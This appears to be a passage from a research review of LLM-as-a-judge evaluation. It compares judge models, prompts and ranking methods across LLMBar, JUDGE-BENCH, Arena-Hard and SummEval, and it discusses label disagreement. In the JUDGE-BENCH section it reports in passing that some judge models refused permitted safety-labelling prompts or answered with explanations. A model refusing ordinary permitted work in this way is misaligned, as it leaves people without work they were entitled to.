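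To make the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers looked for two instructions that were similar but not the same. A weak model answered the first, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The pair consists of "96", which the researchers corrected by hand from the weak model's 144, and a well-written explanation of the formula that never gives the number. For other pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction or a deliberately unhelpful answer, or the researchers wrote the pair themselves.

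ChatGPT-based evaluators gave eight verdicts on each candidate pair for LLMBar, and the pair was dropped if most of the verdicts were right. LLMBar is therefore harder for ChatGPT than for judge models not used in this filtering.

Two experts chose the same answer in 75 of 80 pairs sampled from LLMBar, or 94%. Agreement on MT-Bench is 81% when ties are excluded, which is 13 points lower. Zeng and colleagues instead compare LLMBar with MT-Bench's 63% figure, which includes ties and widens the gap to 31 points.

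A later study, *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), tested many judge models with the same prompt on both parts of LLMBar, on 200 MT-Bench pairs, and on 411 pairs from InstruSum, whose instructions ask for a particular kind of summary. It kept only InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed. Every judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner, so guessing scores 50%. The models are now old, but the pattern of results is useful.

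| Judge model | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.5% | 67.7% | 82.5% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.5% | 58.9% | 73.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 83.0% | 37.3% | 76.0% | 64.4% | 65.2% |
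| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% | 36.4% | 72.8% | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 66.9% | 62.9% |

On the MT-Bench pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo is seven points behind GPT-4o. On the adversarial pairs it is 48 points behind and does much worse than chance, which means it usually chose the attractive answer. The filtering explains some of that, but Llama 2 70B, which was not used in the filtering, did even worse. MT-Bench's labels alone would have given a researcher little reason to pay for GPT-4o.

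Few answers from real assistants look like LLMBar's adversarial ones, so a judge's accuracy on the adversarial answers poorly predicts its accuracy in ordinary use. Those answers matter more when developers train a model to score well with a judge, because training then reinforces whatever the judge overrates.

### Prompt and judge model as separate choices

Most papers that propose an evaluator change the judge model and the prompt at once. Liu and colleagues separated the two by combining 25 open judge models with 15 procedures, which gave 375 evaluators. They also compared the prompts of three well-known benchmarks with a plain prompt that asks which answer is better and gives a few rules about format and bias. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, with the average over the 25 open models in the last column.

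| Prompt | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average | Average, 25 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 85.7% | 66.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| WildBench | 95.5% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 73.7% | 82.2% | 64.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0% | 70.2% | 83.7% | 76.5% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

The plain prompt wins on average, but the ranking of prompts depends on the labels and the judge model. The plain prompt also had an advantage, because Zeng and colleagues wrote it to test judges on LLMBar, which supplies two of the four collections. On MT-Bench's labels, which record which answer a person preferred overall, all three benchmark prompts beat it with GPT-4o, AlpacaEval's by 3.9 points. With 200 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of nearly three points, so some of that lead may be luck. With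 the open models, the AlpacaEval prompt scored 63.1% on the MT-Bench pairs, compared with 70.7% for the plain prompt.

The choice of judge model matters more than the choice of procedure. With the plain prompt, average accuracy ran from 49.6% for the weakest of 38 general models to 85.7% for the best. Averaged over the open models, the 15 procedures ranged only from 60.8% to 67.9%. The procedure also hardly affected how the judge models ranked. Their ranking with the plain prompt had a Spearman correlation of 0.983 with their ranking averaged over all 15 procedures. Someone choosing a judge model can therefore test the candidates with a single sensible prompt.

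Choosing a procedure takes more care because its value depends on the judge model. PRePair, in which the judge examines each answer separately before comparing them, was the best on average, scoring 1.7 points above the plain prompt. But when the researchers paired each procedure with the judge model that suited it best, PRePair ranked seventh. Staging a debate between several roles played by the same model lowered accuracy by about four points and made verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Comparing the answers aspect by aspect in separate steps gave the highest accuracy on MT-Bench (72.5%) but among the lowest on the adversarial pairs (42.3%).

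Asking for an explanation before the verdict, as MT-Bench does, could lower accuracy. GPT-4 scored 73.1% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs when Zeng and colleagues just asked for the better answer, and 80.8% when they added rules such as judging first whether the answer carries out the instruction. Adding a request to reason before the verdict to those rules lowered the score to 76.6%. The explanations often dwelt on the tone and polish of the wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 82.8%, slightly higher than with the rules alone, when it first wrote its own criteria and answer.

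Results on a single test set can hide a judge's weaknesses. Prometheus 2, an open judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, scored 2.5 points higher than its base model, Mixtral 8x7B, on LLMBar's natural pairs and 3 points higher on MT-Bench, but 21.6 points lower on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. It averaged 65.2%, five points below Mixtral. Simply copying GPT-4's preferences can't explain the drop, because GPT-4 itself scored 79.3% on the adversarial pairs. The training may have taught Prometheus 2 the surface features that usually accompany GPT-4's verdicts, which is enough for ordinary pairs. Training a judge need not have this effect, however. OffsetBias, another trained judge, scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 43.6% for its base model, Llama 3 8B.

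### Agreement by kind of label

All four of those collections concern which of two answers follows an instruction better. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) cover a wider range of tasks with JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets and more than 70,000 items, from grammar and translation to medical safety. They tested how well 11 models reproduced the human labels, prompting them with the annotators' original instructions where available. The table gives Cohen's kappa for some of the datasets with categorical labels. The last column gives the agreement between one person and the combined human label, where the data allowed an estimate.

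| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | Which answer follows the instruction | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | – |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar Adversarial | Which answer follows the instruction | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | – |
| ToxicChat | Toxicity of messages | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 | – |
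| Topical Chat | Qualities of a reply | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| Medical-safety | Safety in medical questions | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | – |
| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

Agreement with human labels varied most across datasets. GPT-4o's agreement was close to a person's on factual consistency and close to chance on medical safety. Agreement on safety was low partly because some models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of the requested label. The researchers replaced these replies with random labels, which pulls kappa towards zero but can't by itself push it far below zero. So on DICES-990 the models must have disagreed with people in a consistent direction, though people didn't agree much with each other either.

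Among the six models that followed the required format most reliably, agreement on LLMBar's adversarial pairs ranged from 0.06 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.58 for GPT-4o. If the first answer is the right one in half the pairs, those values correspond to 53% and 79% accuracy. *REIFE*, using its plain prompt, reported 58.9% for Mixtral 8x7B and 80.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two teams with different prompts thus got similar results from the same labels, which rarely happens when the labels differ.

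No model was the best judge on every dataset. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation on graded labels, at 0.50, but on SummEval's news summaries it reached 0.35, while Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.54. On recipes, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.78 exceeded the 0.65 that Bavaresco and colleagues call the human upper bound, though that figure measures a single rater. Asking for reasoning or adding worked examples did not consistently improve the results, much as on LLMBar. All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is the only kind that matters for testing assistants. However, the two kinds of text come from different datasets and tasks, so the difference in agreement may not come from who wrote the text.

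Low agreement can come from noisy labels or from a bad judge, and most collections don't show which. A small experiment in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) mostly rules out noisy labels. Nine people rated 300 answers from a tiny GPT-2 model from 0 to 100, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the answers, so its errors were stable as well as large. Both judges scored the answers too high, Llama by 23 points on average.

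### Rankings of whole models

Most users of an evaluator want to rank models, so single verdicts are only part of what matters. In April 2024 LMSYS compared three benchmarks on the same 20 models, all from the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the team's full paper, repeated the comparison and added a second human ranking, which used only hard English prompts and adjusted for style. The table gives Spearman correlations.

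| Benchmark | English Arena ranking (LMSYS) | English Arena ranking (Li and colleagues) | Hard prompts, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| MT-Bench | 0.913 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.941 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | – | – | 0.986 |

Arena-Hard leads in every column, perhaps partly because its prompts come from the Arena. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench swap places between the first two columns, which use the same models and a human ranking from the same day, and swap again when the human ranking changes. With 20 models, differences of one or two hundredths are too small to justify preferring either.

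Replacing the judge had a much larger effect than replacing the benchmark. Arena-Hard's correlation dropped from 0.94 to 0.77 when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. LMSYS found that Claude tended not to rate any answer much worse than another, even when an error had ruined a piece of code or a proof. Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.705 with Llama 3 70B and 0.965 when they combined the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini.

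A benchmark can also correlate highly with human rankings yet fail to distinguish many pairs of models. LMSYS therefore measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. It was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench. MT-Bench put the 20 models in nearly the right order, but its 160 ratings per model could not rule out the opposite order for more than three quarters of the pairs. A slightly higher MT-Bench score is therefore very weak evidence that one version of a model is better than another.

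These benchmarks differ in their instructions, prompts and rules for combining verdicts, so the table above can't show which difference matters. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied one part of the benchmark at a time. It ranked 18 models with 12 judges and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The table below shows the Spearman correlations on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions for four ways of reaching a ranking. The first corresponds to MT-Bench's ratings and the last to AlpacaEval's win rates, here with GPT-4-0314 as the baseline model.

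| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.560 | 0.205 |
| Ratings turned into wins and losses | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.476 |
| Comparisons between all pairs | 0.911 | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.525 |
| Comparisons with one baseline | 0.909 | 0.874 | 0.862 | 0.453 |

The method makes little difference for the two strong judges. Comparing every model with one baseline works almost as well as comparing all pairs and requires far fewer comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B, the method matters a great deal. Its ratings rank the models poorly when averaged, but well when first converted into comparisons of which model got the higher rating on each instruction. This judge gives almost every answer a similar rating, so the averages barely differ, but the small differences between two answers to the same instruction are still informative.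 The conversion doesn't always help. On Arena-Hard's instructions, Mixtral's average ratings worked better than the converted ones (0.67 against 0.27).

Finer verdicts usually lowered the correlation, even though they should preserve more information than a plain win or loss. When GPT-4o compared all pairs on AlpacaEval's instructions, using a five-step verdict lowered its correlation from 0.88 to 0.66. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation on Arena-Hard's instructions did not fall.

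Gao and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge by its accuracy on single pairs. In *REIFE*, Qwen2.5 72B was right 78.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 67.0%. But on AlpacaEval's instructions, Qwen's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.49 with the Arena's, while Llama's had 0.63. On Arena-Hard's instructions, Qwen's correlation was higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.67.

### Why correlations fell from 0.98

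In spring 2024, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models. Its correlation with human rankings was 0.908 over the 20 strong models in LMSYS's table. The human rankings differed a little between the two comparisons, but the main change was that the second left out the weak models.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let s be the spread of the models' true strengths (their standard deviation, in Arena points), e the typical random error in the evaluator's scores, and h the typical error in the human ranking's scores. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

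correlation = s² / (√(s² + e²) × √(s² + h²))

Take an evaluator with an error of 30 points and, to begin with, a human ranking with no error. If the models have a spread of 150 points, the correlation is 0.98. If the spread is 40 points, it is 0.80, with the same evaluator making the same errors. If the human ranking has an error of 15 points as well, it falls to 0.75. (The formula is for Pearson's correlation, but Spearman's behaves much the same.)

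Gao and colleagues measured the effect directly by recalculating Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with close Arena scores. They left out pairs that were too close to rank even from the human votes. For nearly every evaluator, tau fell steeply as the gap narrowed. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's instructions, it fell by 0.25 for models about 40 Arena points apart. A drop from 0.75 to 0.50, for instance, would double the share of pairs in the wrong order from one in eight to one in four. At a 40-point gap, voters still prefer the better model 56% of the time. Developers who compare two versions of one model often face smaller gaps.

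The most recent test uses strong, closely matched models. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) took 100 random English instructions for the 20 most-compared models in a recent release of Arena votes. They tried several judge models with a prompt they had tuned, and two with the original prompts of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Brackets contain 95% intervals, and costs are per 1,000 verdicts.

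| Evaluator | Kappa | Spearman correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, Arena-Hard prompt | 0.16 | 0.75 (0.41 to 0.93) | $1.14 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39 to 0.91) | $0.36 |
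| GPT-5.4 nano, AlpacaEval prompt | 0.11 | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) | $0.38 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B, a trained judge | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) | $0.74 |

Prompted judges reached correlations between 0.67 and 0.78, far below the 2024 figures. The intervals are too wide to rank these judges. With the same model, AlpacaEval's prompt did about as well as the tuned one, and so did Arena-Hard's, though it cost more than twice as much. The trained judge came last on both measures. Prometheus 2 had similarly scored below its own base model.

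The intervals are wide because there are few models, but this does not explain why the correlation fell. With a true correlation of 0.75, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.90 for 20 models and 0.57 to 0.86 for 38. Judging more instructions would reduce the evaluator's error but would not add models.

Kappa has much narrower intervals, about 0.03 either way, because it is calculated from individual verdicts. Its values are low partly because the labels are again single votes, here between models of similar strength. Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 instructions and agreed with the original votes at a kappa of only 0.2. They write that the judge models outperform this figure, but the best judge in their table reached 0.17. The comparison doesn't show that people are better either, because the relabelled instructions included French ones and, with 200 items,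 a kappa of 0.2 has a margin of roughly 0.14 either way. Most likely, cheap judge models and careful people predict a stranger's vote about equally badly. Stronger judges may not do much better, as Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.20 in Han and Kim's comparison.

The paper also reports the error in Arena points, which is easier to use than a correlation. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the estimated scores of the 20 models were off by 54 points on average. A true gap of 54 points would give the better model 58% of the votes, whereas seven points separated the top two models on the Arena in November 2026. Part of the accuracy came from how the evaluator converts ratings into a preference. The judge rates both answers from 0 to 10, and the evaluator computes

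P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (rating of A − rating of B)))

A score of 10 against a 9 counts as a 57% chance of winning, and a 10 against a 1 counts as 94%. Estimates based on these probabilities had a clearly smaller error than estimates that counted both cases as a full win.

### GPTScore and AlpacaEval on the same labels

None of these studies tests GPTScore and AlpacaEval-type judging on the same instruction-following labels. All 15 procedures in *REIFE* have the judge model write a verdict, as do the evaluators in JudgeArena. The closest to a direct test is *TIGERScore* (2023), which reports item-level correlations for GPTScore on several tasks. On instruction following, GPTScore's Spearman correlation was 0.26 using the source and 0.33 using a reference answer. Neither number is comparable with AlpacaEval's 69% agreement on pairs or with a correlation between rankings of whole models.

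The indirect evidence is mixed. With the same GPT-3.5 model, GPTScore and G-Eval performed almost equally well on news summaries, and perplexity even beat written ratings on FLASK's assistant answers, so scoring by probability may be a reasonable way to use a given judge model, especially a weak one. But *REIFE* shows that accuracy depends mainly on the judge model, and the strongest closed models often don't provide the probabilities that GPTScore needs. AlpacaEval-type judging is therefore probably more accurate in practice, because it can use better judges. It is still unclear whether it is also the better method when the judge model is the same.

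An experiment on LLMBar could settle much of this with little effort. A researcher would have an open-weight model compute the log-probability of both answers in each of the 419 pairs, then ask the same model which answer is better. The researcher would have to report summed and averaged log-probabilities separately, because "96" would have a higher sum than the long explanation of the formula whatever the question was.

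## Whose judgement the human labels record

An experiment on LLMBar would have an advantage over most comparisons because LLMBar's labels are close to facts. Most human labels record what particular people thought at a particular time, in answer to a particular question. If the people, time or question changes, an evaluator's measured agreement with people can change even though the evaluator is the same.

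### Two panels, one set of summaries

SummEval shows how much the choice of human raters can matter. It contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the published data list the two panels' ratings separately. For *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5 32B rate all the summaries with G-Eval's probability-weighted score, then compared the model's ratings with each panel's. The table shows Pearson correlations.

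| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge looks either fairly good or useless depending on the panel. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's weakness doesn't explain its failure with the crowd. Narayanan also tested five smaller Qwen2.5 models. From the smallest to the 32B version, which is 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. GPTScore's and G-Eval's correlations on SummEval, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, must therefore describe agreement with the experts.

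Narayanan then measured what each panel's ratings depend on. Differences between the 16 systems' average ratings account for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowd's, which is what grouping the summaries at random would give. Differences between articles account for 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with 6% for random groups. A crowdworker who gave higher marks to every summary of an exciting story would produce such a pattern. Because all 16 systems summarized the same articles, differences between articles cancel out in the systems' averages and can't help to rank them.

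The usual quality check, reliability, would not have revealed this. It estimates how closely a panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same kind. Five people who all rated how interesting the news was would agree closely, but their ratings would not measure the quality of the summaries. For coherence, reliability was good for both the experts (0.79) and the crowd (0.83). Dividing the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence by the square root of the reliability, which corrects for noise in the labels, raises it only from 0.030 to 0.033.

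Which article was being summarized explains only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on. A reliability of 0.83 means that about 83% of the variation in their average ratings is repeatable, and at most 16% depends on the article. Most of the remaining repeatable variation must come from differences between individual summaries, yet it is unrelated to the experts' ratings and almost unrelated to summary length. Narayanan leaves the cause open. One possible cause is a data error that attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. This would produce the same pattern, and Narayanan's check of the data, which recomputed each panel's internal agreement, would not detect it. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but someone should rule it out before concluding that crowdworkers and experts value different things.

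Unlike the crowd workers, the experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's earlier scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The expert labels are thus partly the result of people adjusting to one another, and the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the second round.

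It is also a study of one dataset, one family of judge models and one prompt template. Narayanan searched 13 other collections, but only SummEval had the separate panels and other data needed to repeat the whole analysis on individual items. AlpacaEval's human labels, for instance, come from crowdworkers alone. In machine translation, a 2021 study had already found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that some automatic metrics matched the professionals more closely.

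### Voters who become harder to please

The same kind of people can also judge differently a year later. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* measured this with 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It compared votes on the same pairs of models over time, using only models whose versions were fixed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

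Harder questions seem to explain only part of the increase. Adjusting for the length of the conversation and each prompt's recorded language, topic and difficulty lowered it only to 1.57 points a month, though the data don't contain the text of the prompts. A change in who visited the site also explains little of it, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters when each was compared with their own earlier votes. The data identify voters by network address, so some may be several people. Newcomers were also harsher, from their first recorded vote. People had probably grown used to better models, though they may also have learned to spot more flaws.

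Choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change (with a margin of error of about two points over the whole period), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A higher standard applies to both answers, so it cancels out in a comparison. The evidence for 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and from December it stayed four to six points below its starting level.

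Rising standards are a reason to prefer pairwise comparisons when human labels come from different periods. Suppose people in 2023 gave a model an average of 4 out of 5 and people in 2026 gave a newer model the same score. The newer model is probably better, because it met a higher standard. An evaluator calibrated to the 2023 ratings would still apply the 2023 standard, so a rule such as "release any model that averages 4" would have become too lenient. The evaluator's scores might still correlate very well with people's within either year, because correlation ignores a constant offset. Yes-or-no verdicts on single requirements have the same problem if the requirement is vague, but not if it is as precise as "exactly three sentences".

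A drop in the share of comparisons with a winner can also affect pairwise rankings. The study counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model when it estimates their strengths. In 2024 voters picked a winner in about 64% of comparisons, and the stronger model won two thirds of those, which gave it a score of about 60% once half wins were included. If the share with a winner fell to 50%, its score would drop to about 58%. The models would keep their order but appear closer in strength.

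A fixed set of old models can correct for the drift. For each of 18 models with many votes, the researchers estimated the monthly rise from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model's own pairs. The average increase fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who collects human ratings could do the same by adding saved answers from old models to each new round.

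### When more than one label is defensible

One rater can also see good reasons for two different labels. Whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may depend on who wrote it and to whom, and the instructions may not define "toxic" precisely enough to settle it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater thinks only one label is right but different raters choose different labels.

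In most studies, raters must choose a single label. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking each rater for a "response set", which is every label the rater considers reasonable. An invented example with 100 comments shows why the difference matters.

| | 20 comments | 30 comments | 50 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one label | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| People, every reasonable label | Toxic | Either | Not toxic |
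| Judge A, one label | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Judge A, every reasonable label | Toxic | Either | Not toxic |
| Judge B, one label | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Judge B, every reasonable label | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

When everyone has to choose one label, judge B agrees with people on all 100 comments and judge A on only 70. But judge A's response sets, the labels it accepts as reasonable for each comment, are the same as people's. It differs only in which label it chooses when more than one is reasonable. If a forum for children wants to hide everything that could reasonably count as toxic, people's response sets include "toxic" for 50 comments. Judge A finds all 50 and judge B misses 30, so the usual test of agreement on single labels would have selected the wrong judge for the forum.

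Collecting more single labels doesn't solve this, because the missing information is not in them. With two options,

share choosing "toxic" = share who accept only "toxic" + f × share who accept both

where f is how often people choose "toxic" when they would accept either label. If 60% choose "toxic", perhaps 60% accept only that label and nobody accepts both. Or perhaps 45% accept only "toxic", 30% accept both, and half of those choose "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, the response sets can be worked out from single labels only if the task has a separate option for every combination, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both labels are reasonable.

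Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect of this problem on 11 real rating tasks. In the final version of their study, which used nine commercial models, the judge chosen by the usual method was up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked best on response sets but second worst on single labels.

These results depend on an assumption about how people would respond, because the datasets contained only single human labels and the researchers simulated the human response sets. They varied how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the judge models. The judge models differed a lot in how they resolved such cases, so it would be surprising if people resolved them all in the same way as the models. But the size of the effect with real human response sets is still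 unknown.

The easiest remedy is to write a clear rule for unclear cases and give it to both people and judge models, which was not done with the advice about ties on MT-Bench. If a study already has single labels, asking for both kinds of answer on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the simulations. If that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the judge's distribution of labels with the human one.

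### Agreement on clear and contested items

An average over all items can hide where an evaluator fails. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much people agreed about them. In MNLI, one of their datasets, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge model.

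| Items | Share of items | Agreement between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge's apparent advantage over people comes entirely from items on which people disagree. Including those items makes it seem to do as well as people overall, but even random labels can look good on them. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they never agree with each other, while a coin toss agrees with each of them half the time. On the items where all five people gave the same label, the judge contradicted them about 11% of the time, and few of those cases can be matters of taste.

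The grouping exaggerates the contrast at both ends. People score a perfect 1.00 on the clear items only because the researchers selected items on which those same people agreed. He and colleagues found that selecting contested items creates a false advantage for the judge. They also checked the clear items, using ratings of commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. When they left one person out and let the other five decide which messages were clear, that person's agreement with the rest fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on how well a message described the change, and to 0.76 on how well it gave the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so at least part of the gap on clear items is real.

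He and colleagues also tested newer judges on the code tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 didn't close the gap. Each agreed with people better than the original study's best judge did in at most four of nine comparisons. On code summaries whose content all three human raters had scored the same, the newer judges' agreement with the human label was between 0.52 and 0.68. These are software tasks with prompts written for older models, so the results may not apply to chat answers.

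Items with a clear label can be scarce when people rate the quality of open-ended text. On SummEval, the three experts gave the same coherence rating to only 12% of the summaries, even after seeing each other's scores. A test that used only unanimous labels would give little information about the other 88%.

### Judge models that agree with each other

Because the human labels have so many problems, one alternative is to ask several judge models and trust their verdict when they agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agreement is a good sign, using 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judge models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated every answer. The table shows average correlations between two individual raters, so no column has higher correlations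 because its labels were averaged first.

| Criterion | Two judge models | A judge model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judge models agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% of the agreement between people. The figure was 66% for hallucinations (invented content) and 88% for task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues consider task quality the only objectively checkable criterion, because it concerns whether the answer meets stated constraints.

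A simple model shows how judges can agree with each other more than with people. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality that people care about (variance 1), a taste that all the judge models share (variance 1), and random error (variance 2). Any two judges then correlate at (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, and half of that comes from the shared taste. One judge correlates with human quality at 1 / √4 = 0.5. Averaging very many judges removes the error but not the shared taste, so the correlation with human quality rises only to 1 / √2, or about 0.71. Raising it further would require judges with different tastes.

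Mukherjee and colleagues compared judge models and a left-out person with the average of the same two people. They report angles, whose cosines are the correlations given here. On linguistic acceptability, the left-out person's correlation was about 0.43, while a single judge model averaged 0.25 and all five together reached about 0.38. On task quality, two judges together did slightly better than the person. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would stay below a single person on both subjective criteria. That estimate extrapolates from five judges, and the predicted shortfall for hallucinations is only about 0.01.

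On a second collection, of health advice in three Indian languages, training three open models on human ratings made them use the rating scale about as widely as people do, but barely improved their agreement with people about which answers were better. One model did better when its prompt also included answers with human ratings, though its correlation with people's ratings was still low, at 0.18.

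The size of the problem probably depends on the language and the task. In Bengali the judge models agreed with each other much more than with people, while in Telugu there was almost no difference. All the data concern Indian languages, and only one criterion was objective, so the exact percentages should not be applied to English chat answers. The warning applies to any study that uses judge models to make its reference labels, such as Roytburg and colleagues' study of self-preference.

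### Noise to average out, or information to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do when people give different labels. The traditional view treats the differences as noise around a correct answer, to be reduced by hiring more careful people, writing clearer instructions and averaging several ratings. *LongEval* (2023) supports this view with a test that had correct answers because the researchers had planted errors in summaries. Crowdworkers classified 62% of cases correctly, against 50% for guessing, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience classified 90% correctly, with an agreement of 0.71. *SummEval* (2020) also interprets the mismatch between its two panels as a sign that good ratings are hard to get from crowdworkers.

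Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that combining several people's labels into one wrongly assumes a single correct answer. People may differ because the question is subjective or because several answers are plausible, and averaging their labels then discards real differences. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, the majority label will favour the short answer, however many more votes are collected. An evaluator that always picks the short answer will score 100% against the majority labels, but a product that follows it will give 40% of users an answer they didn't want.

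Disagreement between labellers can reflect both error and real differences in judgement, even within one dataset. Elangovan and colleagues accept that some variation comes from poor labelling, but point out that a split vote between two models may mean that their answers are about equally good. One way to separate error from real differences is to ask the same people again some weeks later, since careless errors will mostly change while settled preferences will mostly stay the same. Measuring agreement between different people can't separate them, and few of the datasets that researchers use to test evaluators include repeated ratings from the same person.

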